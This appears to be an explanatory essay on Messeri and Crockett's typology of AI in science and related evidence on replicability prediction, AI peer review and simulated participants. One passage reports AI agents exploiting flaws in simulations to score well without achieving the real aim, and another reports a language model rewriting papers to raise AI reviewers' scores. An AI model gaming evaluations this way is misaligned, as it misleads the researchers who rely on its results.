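# Messeri and Crockett's four visions of AI in science: Oracle, Surrogate, Quant and Arbiter

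## How Messeri and Crockett arrived at the four visions

The Oracle, the Surrogate, the Quant and the Arbiter are four roles that scientists imagine for artificial intelligence (AI) in research. An Oracle would read the scientific literature and propose hypotheses. A Surrogate would supply data in place of people or natural systems, a Quant would analyse datasets too large or complex for human minds, and an Arbiter would judge finished research. Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale University, and M. J. Crockett, a cognitive scientist at Princeton University, described these roles in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. *Nature* published the article in March 2024 as a Perspective, a format for arguing a position from existing literature. Messeri and Crockett worried that scientists who trust such tools as partners could produce more while understanding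 less.

### What prompted the paper

On a professional website, Messeri describes a career spent studying the norms and aspirations of expert communities as they build new fields. The Perspective likewise starts with what scientists hope for, then turns to what the hoped-for tools might do to science. Crockett came to the subject as a user of machine learning, which Dartmouth's *Molly Crockett* lists among the methods of Crockett's laboratory, alongside experiments and field studies. In *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Scientific American's interview with the pair, Crockett recalled working with machine learning for several years and growing uneasy at colleagues' excitement about it.

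Messeri and Crockett's first joint work on AI came out of a dispute over replicability, the likelihood that repeating a study with the same methods will give the same result. Early in 2023, Wu Youyou and colleagues used a machine-learning model to predict the replicability of more than 14,000 psychology papers from their text (Medical Xpress, *New AI tool identifies factors that predict the reproducibility of psychology research*, 2023). Crockett thought this was technically implausible and led a letter in reply, *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability* (2023), co-written with Messeri and three others. Two of the co-writers, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, wrote about the letter in AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*.

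A series of papers then proposed that large language models, systems trained on huge quantities of text to produce more of it, could replace human participants in psychology. According to Ars Technica's *Producing more but understanding less* (which misdates the replicability study to 2019), these papers persuaded the pair that the problem was much bigger than one doubtful model. Messeri also told Scientific American that the claims about replacing human subjects convinced them to write something. Two of the four roles therefore match the two claims that prompted the project. The replicability model became an example of an Arbiter, and the simulated participants became Surrogates.

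### How they built the typology

Messeri and Crockett explain their method in two sentences beneath a table. They analysed recent publications about how AI could improve the production of knowledge across scientific disciplines. They included papers that used the general phrase "artificial intelligence" and papers that named a specific AI method, most often machine learning, natural language processing or large language models. *Nature* received the manuscript on 31 July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT, and the newest works in its reference list date from 2023, so the hopes it describes are from that period.

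Messeri and Crockett do not name the databases they searched, the dates the search covered or the number of papers they read. They describe no coding scheme (written rules for assigning passages to categories), and they do not count how many papers fell under each role. HealthExec's *3 ‘illusions,’ 3 ‘visions’ that AI-using researchers need to know to avoid* puts the material at "100 or so" papers, manuscripts, conference proceedings and books, but gives no source for the number. *Doing more but learning less*, Yale's announcement of the paper (Cummings, 2024), gives no figure. A hundred is plausible, but readers cannot recover the original set by counting references. The Perspective has 187, and the 49 that appear in the descriptions of the four roles include critics of AI and big data as well as enthusiasts.

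A few clear quotations are enough to show that a vision exists, and readers can look up every one that Messeri and Crockett use. But they would have needed the counts and the coding scheme to show that a vision is common, or that other readers of the same papers would also have arrived at four roles rather than three or six.

Messeri and Crockett also say that their list is not exhaustive. They kept the visions most relevant to the epistemic risks they wanted to discuss, and they define epistemic risks as those that arise from holding incorrect beliefs. This is a reasonable way to focus an argument, but because they chose visions that bear on epistemic risk, the fact that all four carry such risks is no evidence about the visions they left out.

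### The four roles

The table at the centre of the Perspective assigns each role to one stage of the research pipeline, the sequence of design, data collection, data analysis and peer review that a study passes through. In paraphrase, its contents are these:

| Vision | Research stage | Human limit to overcome | Promised tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Study design | There is more literature than anyone can digest, its quality varies, its readers are biased, and there are too many research paths to choose from | Searches, evaluates and summarises the literature objectively and efficiently, and generates new hypotheses |
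| Surrogate | Data collection | Data are too hard, slow or expensive to obtain | Generates accurate stand-in data for complex natural systems, including human participants |
| Quant | Data analysis | Datasets are too large or complex to curate and analyse | Goes beyond human intellect in curating and analysing such datasets, and so produces new knowledge |
| Arbiter | Peer review | There are too many papers and proposals to review, and reviewers are biased | Evaluates scientific merit and the replicability of findings objectively and efficiently |

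Suppose a team of psychologists wants to know whether people give more to charity when a stranger promises to match the gift. At the design stage, an Oracle would read the few thousand papers on charitable giving, pick out the sound ones, and suggest an idea the team had missed, such as that matching works only when donors learn the stranger's name. To collect the data, the team would normally recruit 2,000 adults, give each of them ten dollars, and record how much they gave away. With a Surrogate, the team would instead prompt a language model to answer as 2,000 different people, such as a retired nurse in Ohio or a student in Lagos.

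A Quant would sort the written reasons for giving into themes and search them, along with millions of donation records, for patterns that predict a gift, including ones no person would have spotted. After the team writes up the result, an Arbiter at the journal would score the manuscript for merit and estimate how likely the study is to replicate.

The team could use any one of these tools without the others, and a single language model might do all four jobs, since the names describe jobs rather than tools. But Messeri and Crockett expect one role to create demand for the next. Surrogates produce large datasets, which researchers need Quants to analyse. When teams collect and analyse data faster, they write more papers on charitable giving, so journals need Arbiters to judge them and the next team needs an Oracle to summarise them.

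### Productivity and objectivity

Messeri and Crockett find the same two hopes in all four visions. One is productivity, meaning more scientific work from the same time, money and attention. The other is objectivity, by which they mean freedom from bias and subjectivity. Scientists expect both to lead to better understanding.

Scientists present AI as a way to be more productive in all four roles. They describe Oracles and Arbiters as ways to cope with an overwhelming number of publications, Surrogates as participants who don't get tired, and Quants as a way to analyze datasets that established statistical methods can't handle. In the charitable-giving study, AI might cut a year of recruiting and coding to a week.

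The evidence that all four visions promise objectivity is more uneven than Messeri and Crockett's summary suggests. It is strongest for Oracles and Arbiters, at the two ends of the research pipeline. Some of the researchers they cite expect Oracles to be less prone than people to cherry-pick papers that favour a hypothesis, and Arbiters to be less prone to favouritism. The Oracle in the example would have no theory of its own about generosity to defend, and the Arbiter would have no friends among the manuscript's authors. Advocates of Surrogates hope instead for data that represent a vast range of human experience, which means including every viewpoint, whereas an impartial judge is supposed to have none. Messeri and Crockett's description of Quants contains no quotation about removing bias. The hope is that Quants will find features in the data that are "cognitively inaccessible to human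 minds". All four visions do plainly share the hope of greater productivity.

### Predictive and generative AI

The visions that Messeri and Crockett collected draw mainly on two kinds of AI, predictive and generative. Predictive AI learns patterns in a training dataset and uses them to classify new cases or forecast outcomes. Messeri and Crockett's examples are neural networks that label images and statistical models that forecast political events. Generative AI learns the distribution of its training data, roughly which combinations of features occur and how often, and produces new samples from that distribution. Image generators and language models such as GPT-4 work this way.

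A predictive model would take a donor's age, income and past gifts and return the probability that the donor gives again, while a generative model would write answers for an imaginary donor. The two types overlap somewhat, because a language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and a researcher can also use one to sort answers into categories.

The roles mix predictive and generative AI. Arbiters include predictive tools that estimate replicability and generative ones that write referee reports. Quants include predictive tools that annotate protein functions and generative ones that label passages of text. Surrogates rely most on generative AI because their purpose is to make new data. Messeri and Crockett define each role by its goal, not its technique, so a Quant of late 2026 can work quite differently from one of 2023.

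### What a vision is

"Vision" is a central term in the typology, but it is not among the 13 entries in the Perspective's glossary. As Messeri and Crockett use the word, a vision is a future role for AI that scientists propose in print, whether or not any tool yet fills it. Messeri told Scientific American that they chose the word because people were exploring and proposing all of these uses without necessarily carrying them out successfully.

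A tool, by contrast, is something a scientist can run today. A tool can fail while the vision behind it survives, because the vision's supporters expect a later version to do better. In their letter, Crockett and Messeri criticized one model for predicting replicability. Even if they had completely discredited it, people would still have wanted an automatic judge of research. A tool can also fulfill part of a vision. Biologists were already using AI to annotate proteins when Messeri and Crockett wrote their paper, which cites that work under the Quant.

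Messeri and Crockett could describe the visions without predicting that they would come true. In Data & Society's *The Craft of Science with AI* (2026), one of the two recalled that they took the visions seriously and asked how science would have to change for such a future to be viable. That question is worth asking even if that future never arrives. The same speaker then came closer to a prediction, summing up the paper's message as "we probably will enter an era" of producing more and understanding less. The wording in the 2024 paper was weaker, saying that the spread of AI tools "risks introducing" such a phase.

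Messeri and Crockett are not recommending the roles, although many of the scientists they quote are. Messeri told Ars Technica that it was not for the two of them to say what AI ought to be, and that they were observing how others positioned it. Those observations involve some interpretation, and a vision can go further than its sources. In the section on Arbiters, Messeri and Crockett cite a paper on AI-assisted peer review by Alessandro Checco and colleagues, and acknowledge its caution that AI should not at present fully replace human experts. They themselves infer that the vision points to a future in which this caution no longer applies, and they may well be right.

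Messeri and Crockett capitalise Oracle, Surrogate, Quant and Arbiter to signal that the visions "are not inevitable" and come out of collective human work. The capital is meant to make the Oracle, for example, look like a character that somebody invented. Messeri told Scientific American that talk of inevitability is "mistaking the desire by some for a prophecy for all".

### When a vision becomes a responsibility

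The distinction is easy to miss. HealthExec presented the visions as mistakes in which scientists see AI "as something it’s not". By contrast, *Artificial intelligence in contact sports research* (Walmsley and Bailey, 2026) introduces them as "four overarching responsibilities that AI bears". That paper is about concussion and the longer-term brain damage that rugby, American football and martial arts can cause.

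That phrase leaves out the scientists. In the original, researchers with too many papers to read, or too little money for participants, imagine a tool that would help them. In the new version AI already has the role, so readers have no reason to ask who wanted it to or whether it should. "Responsibility" also suggests that someone can hold AI to account. Walmsley and Bailey reject this a few pages later, writing that legal and ethical responsibility for research stays entirely with its human authors. They are often more careful in the details than in this wording. They write that Surrogates for patients "may soon become viable", and they suggest simulated heads and necks that would predict which brain structures an impact harms most. These are visions in the original sense, because they propose roles for tools that don't exist yet.

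Walmsley and Bailey broaden the Arbiter category. They propose, openly as an extension, an AI arbiter for deciding when a concussed athlete can play again, which would combine reported symptoms and psychological readiness with blood biomarkers. They want it to support clinical judgement and weaken the pressure from clubs and competitions to return too early. The proposal shares the hope for an impartial judge found in peer review, but this arbiter would assess a patient, while Messeri and Crockett's Arbiter assesses papers and proposals. Walmsley and Bailey also suggest that an ethics committee could use an AI arbiter to screen applications before its members read them. That is much closer to the original role because it involves judging research, though the committee checks for safety and ethics, while a journal's Arbiter would check for merit.

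## Oracle and Arbiter: AI to read and judge research

Messeri and Crockett place the Oracle and the Arbiter at opposite ends of the research pipeline but present both as answers to the same problem, which is that scientists publish more than other scientists can read. *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, a post by the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes openness in research, reports that world output grew from just under 4 million publications in 2000 to more than 10 million in 2024. The center warns that AI-assisted and fully AI-generated papers could now overwhelm journals. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report that the AAAI conference, a major annual AI research meeting, received about 15,000 submissions for 2025 and more than 30,000 for 2026. AI probably contributed to that doubling, but neither count separates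 papers written with AI from the rest, and the worldwide growth began two decades before ChatGPT.

### What an Oracle would do

Messeri and Crockett found much of the case for Oracles in writing about literature reviews. In a 2022 article on AI and literature reviews, Wagner, Lukyanenko and Paré worried that the volume of publications would exceed what people can process. The same year, Müller and three colleagues compared AI tools across types of review and described them as more precise and exhaustive than people, with less researcher bias. In a 2018 feature for *Nature*, Extance raised the hope that AI would also reveal hidden connections between findings.

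These hopes need different tests. A librarian can check exhaustiveness by counting the relevant papers a tool missed. Hidden connections are harder to check, because a connection nobody noticed before may not exist, and someone has to run an experiment to find out.

By 2026 companies were selling or demonstrating tools for both jobs. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* (Hosseini, Murad and Resnik, 2026) describes several AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. OpenAI's Deep Research searches the internet and analyses what it finds. Google's AI co-scientist looks for patterns in published work, generates hypotheses and puts them through a simulated scientific debate. Another agent, otto-SR, carries out systematic reviews, which try to find and weigh every relevant study on a question. Its developers say it did twelve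 work-years of reviewing in two days with exceptional accuracy.

The speed is believable, but accuracy matters more, and the claims about otto-SR's accuracy come from its own developers. Readers of a review can't see which studies the software missed. Hosseini and colleagues add that agents make factual and citation errors, and that finding and fixing these can take more work than doing the job the old way. They also worry that students who never do a tedious review by hand may not learn enough to check one.

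### Is AlphaFold an Oracle?

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, doesn't fit the typology neatly. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. Messeri and Crockett class it as an Oracle, among tools that generate new hypotheses from vast amounts of literature. But AlphaFold learned from databases of protein sequences and laboratory-measured structures rather than from papers, so it sounds more like a Quant.

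Their other examples make Oracles harder to distinguish from Quants. They count software that annotates a protein's function as a Quant, but AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure, as an Oracle. A biologist could use both to study the same protein.

The case for calling AlphaFold an Oracle is stronger when we consider how people use its output. A predicted shape is a guess that a laboratory can test. It can also help a team decide which experiment to run first, which is part of study design. If the team instead ran AlphaFold on 10,000 sequences and searched the results for families of similar shapes, it would be using AlphaFold as a Quant. The four names describe jobs, so AlphaFold can fit different ones depending on its use, and the only mistake is to assign it one permanently.

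The word "oracle" had another meaning before the Perspective appeared. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle whose predictions about particle collisions, chemical reactions and proteins are always correct. In *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024) use the word for any black box that makes accurate predictions, and they call AlphaFold 2 perhaps the most celebrated example. An oracle in this sense doesn't have to read anything. Kaiser's group lists finding hidden patterns in large datasets among its uses, which is the Quant's role in Messeri and Crockett's typology.

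Krenn and colleagues argue that scientists would not be satisfied with an oracle that was always right. They borrow a definition of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, in which scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory of it and can recognise the theory's consequences, at least in outline, without doing the exact calculation. Suppose an oracle could state exactly how much money any appeal letter would raise. That might be all a charity wanted, but a psychologist who studies giving would have to consult the oracle about every new letter, because its earlier answers would not help them guess the next one.

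AlphaFold leaves a gap of this kind. Kaiser and colleagues quote the biochemist Alan Fersht, who observed that working out a protein's folding pathway is a different challenge from predicting its final structure.

Messeri and Crockett cite Krenn's paper to support the claim that Oracles can detract from scientific understanding, but the paper makes a milder claim. Krenn and colleagues write that AlphaFold doesn't directly provide new understanding but could help people gain it. They say computers already help as a microscope, showing what experiments can't reach, and as a source of surprising ideas. Humans do the understanding in both cases, and Krenn and colleagues had found no computer that understood anything new by itself. On their account, a prediction leaves the work unfinished. It would make understanding worse only if scientists also had a habit of stopping once they had the prediction.

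### What an Arbiter would do

In a 2021 paper on AI-assisted peer review that Messeri and Crockett cite, Checco and colleagues give the constant growth in submissions as a reason for new tools. They also suggest that developing AI for peer review can uncover biases in human decisions. Presumably, a model trained on past decisions picks up any favouritism in them, and researchers can then measure it in the model. But then the same model would repeat that favouritism if it were used to judge papers.

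In a 2022 article on whether machine learning can assess the quality of published papers, Thelwall wrote about AI's potential to replace peer review. Altmejd and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, hoped for "systematic, fast, and accurate" forecasts of whether studies would replicate. They said their model was for predicting replicability, not understanding its causes, and warned that the consequences could be unpredictable if researchers changed their practices in response to it.

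### The replicability dispute

Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, tried to estimate replication rates for nearly everything six leading psychology journals had published in twenty years. Nobody could do that by hand, because a single replication in psychology can take 300 days on average, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Machine learning model has the potential to scale up replication research*.

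The team used 388 studies that other researchers had already tried to replicate to train a model to distinguish the successes from the failures by the papers' text. According to Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023) in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, the model processed the text with two methods, TF-IDF and word2vec. TF-IDF gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one paper and rare in the others, while word2vec turns words into lists of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Two standard classifiers then used these features to estimate each paper's chance of replicating. The team had removed statistics such as sample sizes from the training text. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight in *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the “Replication Crisis”* (2023) that such numbers were basically uncorrelated with replication, and that a 5,000-word paper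 might contain only five important numbers.

The team then ran the model on 14,126 papers from 2000 to 2019. The average score was 0.42, or roughly a 42 per cent chance of replicating. Experiments scored about 39 per cent and other kinds of study about 50 per cent. Personality research scored 55 per cent and developmental psychology 36 per cent. Papers with more media attention scored lower, and the prestige of an author's university made no difference.

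Ars Technica may date the study to 2019 because the sample ends that year. The date may also come from a conference talk about an earlier model trained on 96 studies, Yang (2019), in *The Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Machine Intelligence*.

Uzzi told Kellogg Insight that the model was right about 75 per cent of the time, on a par with a prediction market in which many experts pool their forecasts. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos give the original study's accuracy as 68 per cent and its AUC as 0.74. This AUC means that if we picked at random one study that replicated and one that failed, the model would give the first a higher score 74 per cent of the time. Uzzi's figure may be the AUC rounded up or come from a different set of studies.

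In *AI Snake Oil*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain the objections they made with Crockett, Messeri and Xuechunzi Bai in *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability*. They thought 388 papers was an extremely small training set. Those papers also differed from the 14,000 that Wu's team went on to score, because people had considered them important enough to replicate and most came from prestigious journals. Machine-learning models can lose a lot of accuracy when new cases differ even slightly from the training cases. Wu's team had recommended the model for studies especially hard to repeat, such as ten-year studies, but Kapoor and Narayanan replied that these would be the least like the training set.

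Their other main objection was that if a journal or funder relied on a score based on the wording of papers, authors would change the wording to raise their scores. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight about the team's plans for a website where researchers could get a score for a manuscript before submitting it. A low score was meant to make them rethink the study, but they could instead rewrite the text until the score went up.

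Mottelson and Kontogiorgos tried to rebuild the model. They found 37 duplicate entries among the 388, and three papers with contradictory labels. Their direct copy was right 63 per cent of the time. In a sample of 100 papers, its scores rose with the number of nouns and fell with the number of named people, places and organisations. Neither number is obviously related to whether a result is true. Journals have house styles, so a model that learns from style may partly be ranking journals when it appears to rank subfields. When Mottelson and Kontogiorgos corrected the data and retuned the model, the estimate for developmental psychology rose noticeably.

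Wu, Yang and Uzzi answered both letters in *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos* (2023). In its subtitle, they defended the scientific significance of machine learning and its future in replicability research. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in AI Snake Oil that the team hadn't engaged with the substance of their letter and had mistaken a citation of Ruha Benjamin's book *Race After Technology* for a citation of a Jim Crow law. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged one technical defence, that the team had trained the model on one subfield and tested it on another, but thought it inadequate because every subfield in that test came from the same unusual set of papers.

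The critics had good grounds for objecting to the field-wide percentages, but the text of a paper may still contain information about whether it will replicate. After Mottelson and Kontogiorgos removed the bad entries and adjusted the method, accuracy rose to 70 per cent, slightly above the original. *The Language of Non Replicable Research*, a later article in *Psychological Science*, found that text still predicted replication after controlling for many facts about the paper, its authors and the study design. Sloppy research may well read differently from careful research, but that helps an Arbiter only while authors have no reason to imitate the style of careful research.

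### Larger tests of replicability prediction

A much larger test had already begun in 2019, when the US defence research agency DARPA started a programme called SCORE. The official who thought of it imagined something like a credit score for research, Zimmer (2026) reported in *The New York Times*. The programme drew claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers and asked both people and machines to predict which would replicate. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, then tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 of the papers, and succeeded with 151 of them.

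People did fairly well. Two methods of collecting human forecasts, one based on structured group discussion and the other on a prediction market, reached 76 and 78 per cent accuracy on their best measures, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) built three AI systems, including a market in which bots traded, but none could tell replicable claims from the others. They had designed the systems to predict what human experts would say and had few replication results to work with, so the failure is stronger evidence against those three designs than against using AI to assess replicability.

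The Center for Open Science then opened the problem to anyone through its Predicting Replicability Challenge, which began in 2025. Teams estimated the probability that each claim would replicate. The organisers graded them by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for a claim that replicated and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it fails, while answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

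| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate, top fifth of forecasts | Replication rate, bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 0 | about 4 points above the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 | 61% | 29% |

The table's figures come from the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. The jump in the second round is real progress, and one likely reason is that teams could by then train on the first round's results. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports median accuracy of 51 per cent in the first and 63 per cent in the second.

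The third round is the most informative because the organisers took its claims from a project on health behaviour, whereas the first two rounds had used SCORE. The models could still sort strong claims from weak ones, but their probabilities were too high, perhaps because teams were used to a replication rate above 50 per cent and only 46 per cent of the new claims replicated. This resembles the problem that Crockett and the other letter-writers had raised in 2023, although 41 claims are too few to be conclusive. Before the round, the Center for Open Science had said that automated prediction would need Brier scores consistently below 0.20 to be a workable solution to the shortage of reviewers.

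### AI reviewers at conferences

Conferences have been quicker to use AI in peer review. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI gave all 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review, alongside at least two human reviews. Biswas and colleagues, who ran the pilot, had the system examine each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The system could run code to check the mathematics, and it searched earlier publications to judge significance, so this Arbiter also did some of the work of an Oracle. It then criticised and revised its own draft. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

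The organisers collected 5,834 survey responses, about 2,000 of them on the AI reviews. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest gap was 0.67 on a scale from −2 to 2, for spotting technical errors. Respondents also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and overemphasised minor points more. Of the committee members who answered, 47 per cent said that the AI had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49 per cent said that it had missed things a human would probably have noticed.

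Respondents volunteered and knew which review was the AI's, so the survey is better evidence of what people liked than of which reviews were right. The AAAI pilot is also a weak test of an Arbiter, because the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and only assisted the people who judged the papers. Only 14 per cent of the committee members said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

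Reviewers elsewhere already use AI to do some of the scoring. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, studied all 75,800 reviews from another AI conference, ICLR 2026, which lets reviewers use language models. Detection software had labelled 21 per cent of them as AI-generated. Bans on AI use are also hard to enforce. Some ICML 2026 reviewers used AI after agreeing not to. The organisers caught this in about 1 per cent of all reviews and rejected 497 papers as a result.

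Baumann's group also had AI agents review 60 of the ICLR papers. The agents' scores correlated at only 0.15 with the human scores, but at 0.49 with each other. The agents also scored papers higher, with one model averaging 7.3 and another 6.1, compared with 4.3 for people. Among the real ICLR reviews, human scores better predicted which papers the conference accepted, although the committee's decisions could themselves be wrong.

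The group's experiment on gaming is more damaging. They gave a language model the full text of a paper and its first AI review, and asked it to rewrite the paper. The AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers an average of 0.45 points higher, though the rewrites involved no new experiments and no human help. An author could do this without breaking any current conference rule. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted in 2023 that authors would adjust their wording to suit a model, and three years later a single prompt could make those adjustments.

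Baumann and colleagues also complain that AI reviews are too alike. In their simulation, AI reviews of the same paper were 8.7 per cent more similar than human ones, and more than a fifth of one model's reviews included a question about how "the method" would handle something. The effect was much smaller in the real ICLR data. Some AAAI respondents, by contrast, liked having an impartial review as protection against the variability of human reviewers. Both views have merit. A 2021 experiment at the NeurIPS conference showed that whether a paper is accepted depends a lot on which reviewers it gets, which is hard to defend as a benefit of diversity. But reviewers also disagree because one knows the statistics and another knows the field, and an editor who replaced both with copies of the same model would lose the second perspective.

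## Surrogate and Quant: AI to supply and analyse data

Surrogates and Quants deal with the data behind the papers that Oracles and Arbiters handle. Messeri and Crockett found two forms of Surrogate in the literature. In the social sciences, a language model answers in place of human participants, and in physics and biology, a generative model makes artificial examples of natural things.

### Synthetic data in physics and biology

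The natural scientists whom Messeri and Crockett cite proposed simulating cosmological structures, medical images and sequences of DNA or RNA. Some wanted to study the simulated data directly, while others wanted to enlarge a small dataset so that a model trained on it would work better on new cases. For example, if a hospital had 300 scans of a rare tumour, a generative model trained on them could produce 3,000 more, which might help diagnostic software recognise the tumour from other angles or in poorer images. But the extra scans are unlikely to show a variant of the tumour that was missing from the original 300.

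Natural scientists can often catch bad synthetic data by running the experiment. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that computers can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but laboratories still have to make and measure the materials. They want to use simulations to filter ideas before expensive tests, but not as like-for-like replacements for experiments. They also warn that autonomous AI agents are good at finding flaws in a simulation that let them score well without achieving the real aim.

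### Simulated participants

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes two common ways to simulate people. A researcher can give a language model someone's age, gender and education, describe an experimental condition, and ask how that type of person would respond. They can also build a "digital twin" of a real person from that person's earlier survey answers or interview transcripts.

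Argyle and colleagues (2023) took the first approach and checked that their "silicon" samples reproduced the spread of answers in human subgroups. Dillion and colleagues (2023) asked whether language models can replace human participants and answered with a cautious yes. They liked the idea of participants who "can rapidly answer hundreds of questions without fatigue" and need fewer incentives than people. Grossmann and colleagues (2023) hoped that properly trained models would represent "a vast array of human experiences and perspectives" and so portray human behaviour more accurately than conventional methods.

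The savings could be large. Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives* (2026) mentions exploratory research that cost $2,125 with simulated participants, against an estimated $375,000 with real ones. According to the essay, nobody wants to replace human participants entirely. That may be true now, but early advocates often wrote as if they wanted to. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, quotes proposals to "substitute", "supplant" and "replace" people.

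Lin thinks replacing people with a language model is a mistake in principle, because the model has no opinions for a survey to measure. How it completes the sentence "Mao Zedong was..." depends on the texts it was trained on. Lin expects a model trained only on simplified Chinese to describe Mao more favourably than one trained only on English or traditional Chinese. A researcher might still find the answers useful if they match what people say.

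### How well simulated participants match real ones

In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments from the United States, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate the responses of representative samples of Americans. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones, and GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so memorised results can't fully explain it.

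GPT-4 was much worse at estimating the size of the effects. In a commentary on the study, the economist Steve Bickley puts GPT-4's estimates at around twice the real values. A team could rely on it to predict which of two messages would work better, but not to work out whether the difference was worth paying for.

One cause is that simulated people are too alike. Psychologists often measure an effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary within a group. Suppose people give $5 to charity on average without a matched gift and $6 with one, and the standard deviation is $4. Then *d* is 0.25. If the averages for simulated donors also differ by $1 but the standard deviation is only $1, *d* is 1, four times too large.

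More capable models have not solved this. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, simulated participants in 15 studies. An open model missed the true *d* by 0.798 on average, while three stronger models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, missed it by 1.254 to 3.895. Ye and colleagues blame the later stages of training, in which developers reward answers that people judge helpful or socially desirable, making the simulated participants less varied.

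Ye and colleagues' own model, Chiron, missed by only 0.224. Its effect sizes correlated with the human ones at 0.873, compared with 0.540 to 0.703 for the other models. Since scientists rarely publish the answers of individual participants, Ye and colleagues invented respondents whose answers matched the averages, spreads and effects in published studies, and trained Chiron on those. It correctly found no effect in 14 comparisons, against two to five for the other models, but detected fewer of the real effects. This is a big improvement, but a model that learns from published effects may also learn their exaggerations, and many of the published claims tested in the SCORE programme failed to replicate.

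Predicting an individual is harder than predicting an average. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies on people who had already answered over 500 questions about themselves, and also put the questions from these studies to the people's digital twins. They measured accuracy across 164 outcomes as 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the answer scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.833.

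| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (same prompt for everyone) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The accuracy figures make the twins look better than they are, because random answers already score 0.629. Giving the model personal answers as well as demographic facts barely improved its accuracy. It did help the model rank people, but a correlation of about 0.20 is weak, similar to the one between height and intelligence. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any version was 0.232.

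The twins also seem to have learned published findings from psychology. People tend to keep whichever option someone has preselected for them, and the twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic test but not in a newly designed one. If a model has learned the expected result of a famous experiment, its success in replicating that experiment is weak evidence of how it would do on a new one.

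### Illusions of generalizability

Advocates hoped Surrogates would help with an old weakness of psychology, its reliance on participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries. Crockett and Messeri (2025) argue in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science* that Surrogates could entrench this reliance. An "illusion of generalizability" is their term for the belief that findings apply more widely than they do.

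Messeri and Crockett's argument starts with the human data that researchers use to test a Surrogate. Much of the available data comes from simple online tasks, which are cheap to run. A Surrogate that matches the data can imitate people doing such tasks. If researchers then treat it as a model of people in general, they have less reason to study anyone or anything the tasks left out. Nautilus quotes Crockett and Messeri's warning that "the gap between the complicated human and the tamed laboratory subject becomes ever wider".

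*How did we come to expect so much from AI machines* (Ross, 2026) reports a November 2026 talk in which Crockett called such tasks DEAD, short for decontextualized, engineered, anonymized and disembodied. Crockett's example was a study of generosity that gives people $10 on a computer and asks if they want to share it with an anonymous participant. The players don't know why the other person might need money, can't offer anything else, and never see a face. The result may be a sound measure of what people do in that game, but the game wouldn't show that someone who keeps all $10 might spend every weekend caring for a sick neighbour. The imagined study of matched gifts, with its $10 per person, has the same limitation even with human participants.

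Centaur is a good test of this argument because it does so well on tasks of this kind. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it by training a language model on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of participants outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did in all but one experiment. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, against 0.56 for the specialised models, which means that it typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64 per cent, while the specialised models gave it about 57 per cent. It also still predicted choices well when the researchers replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets.

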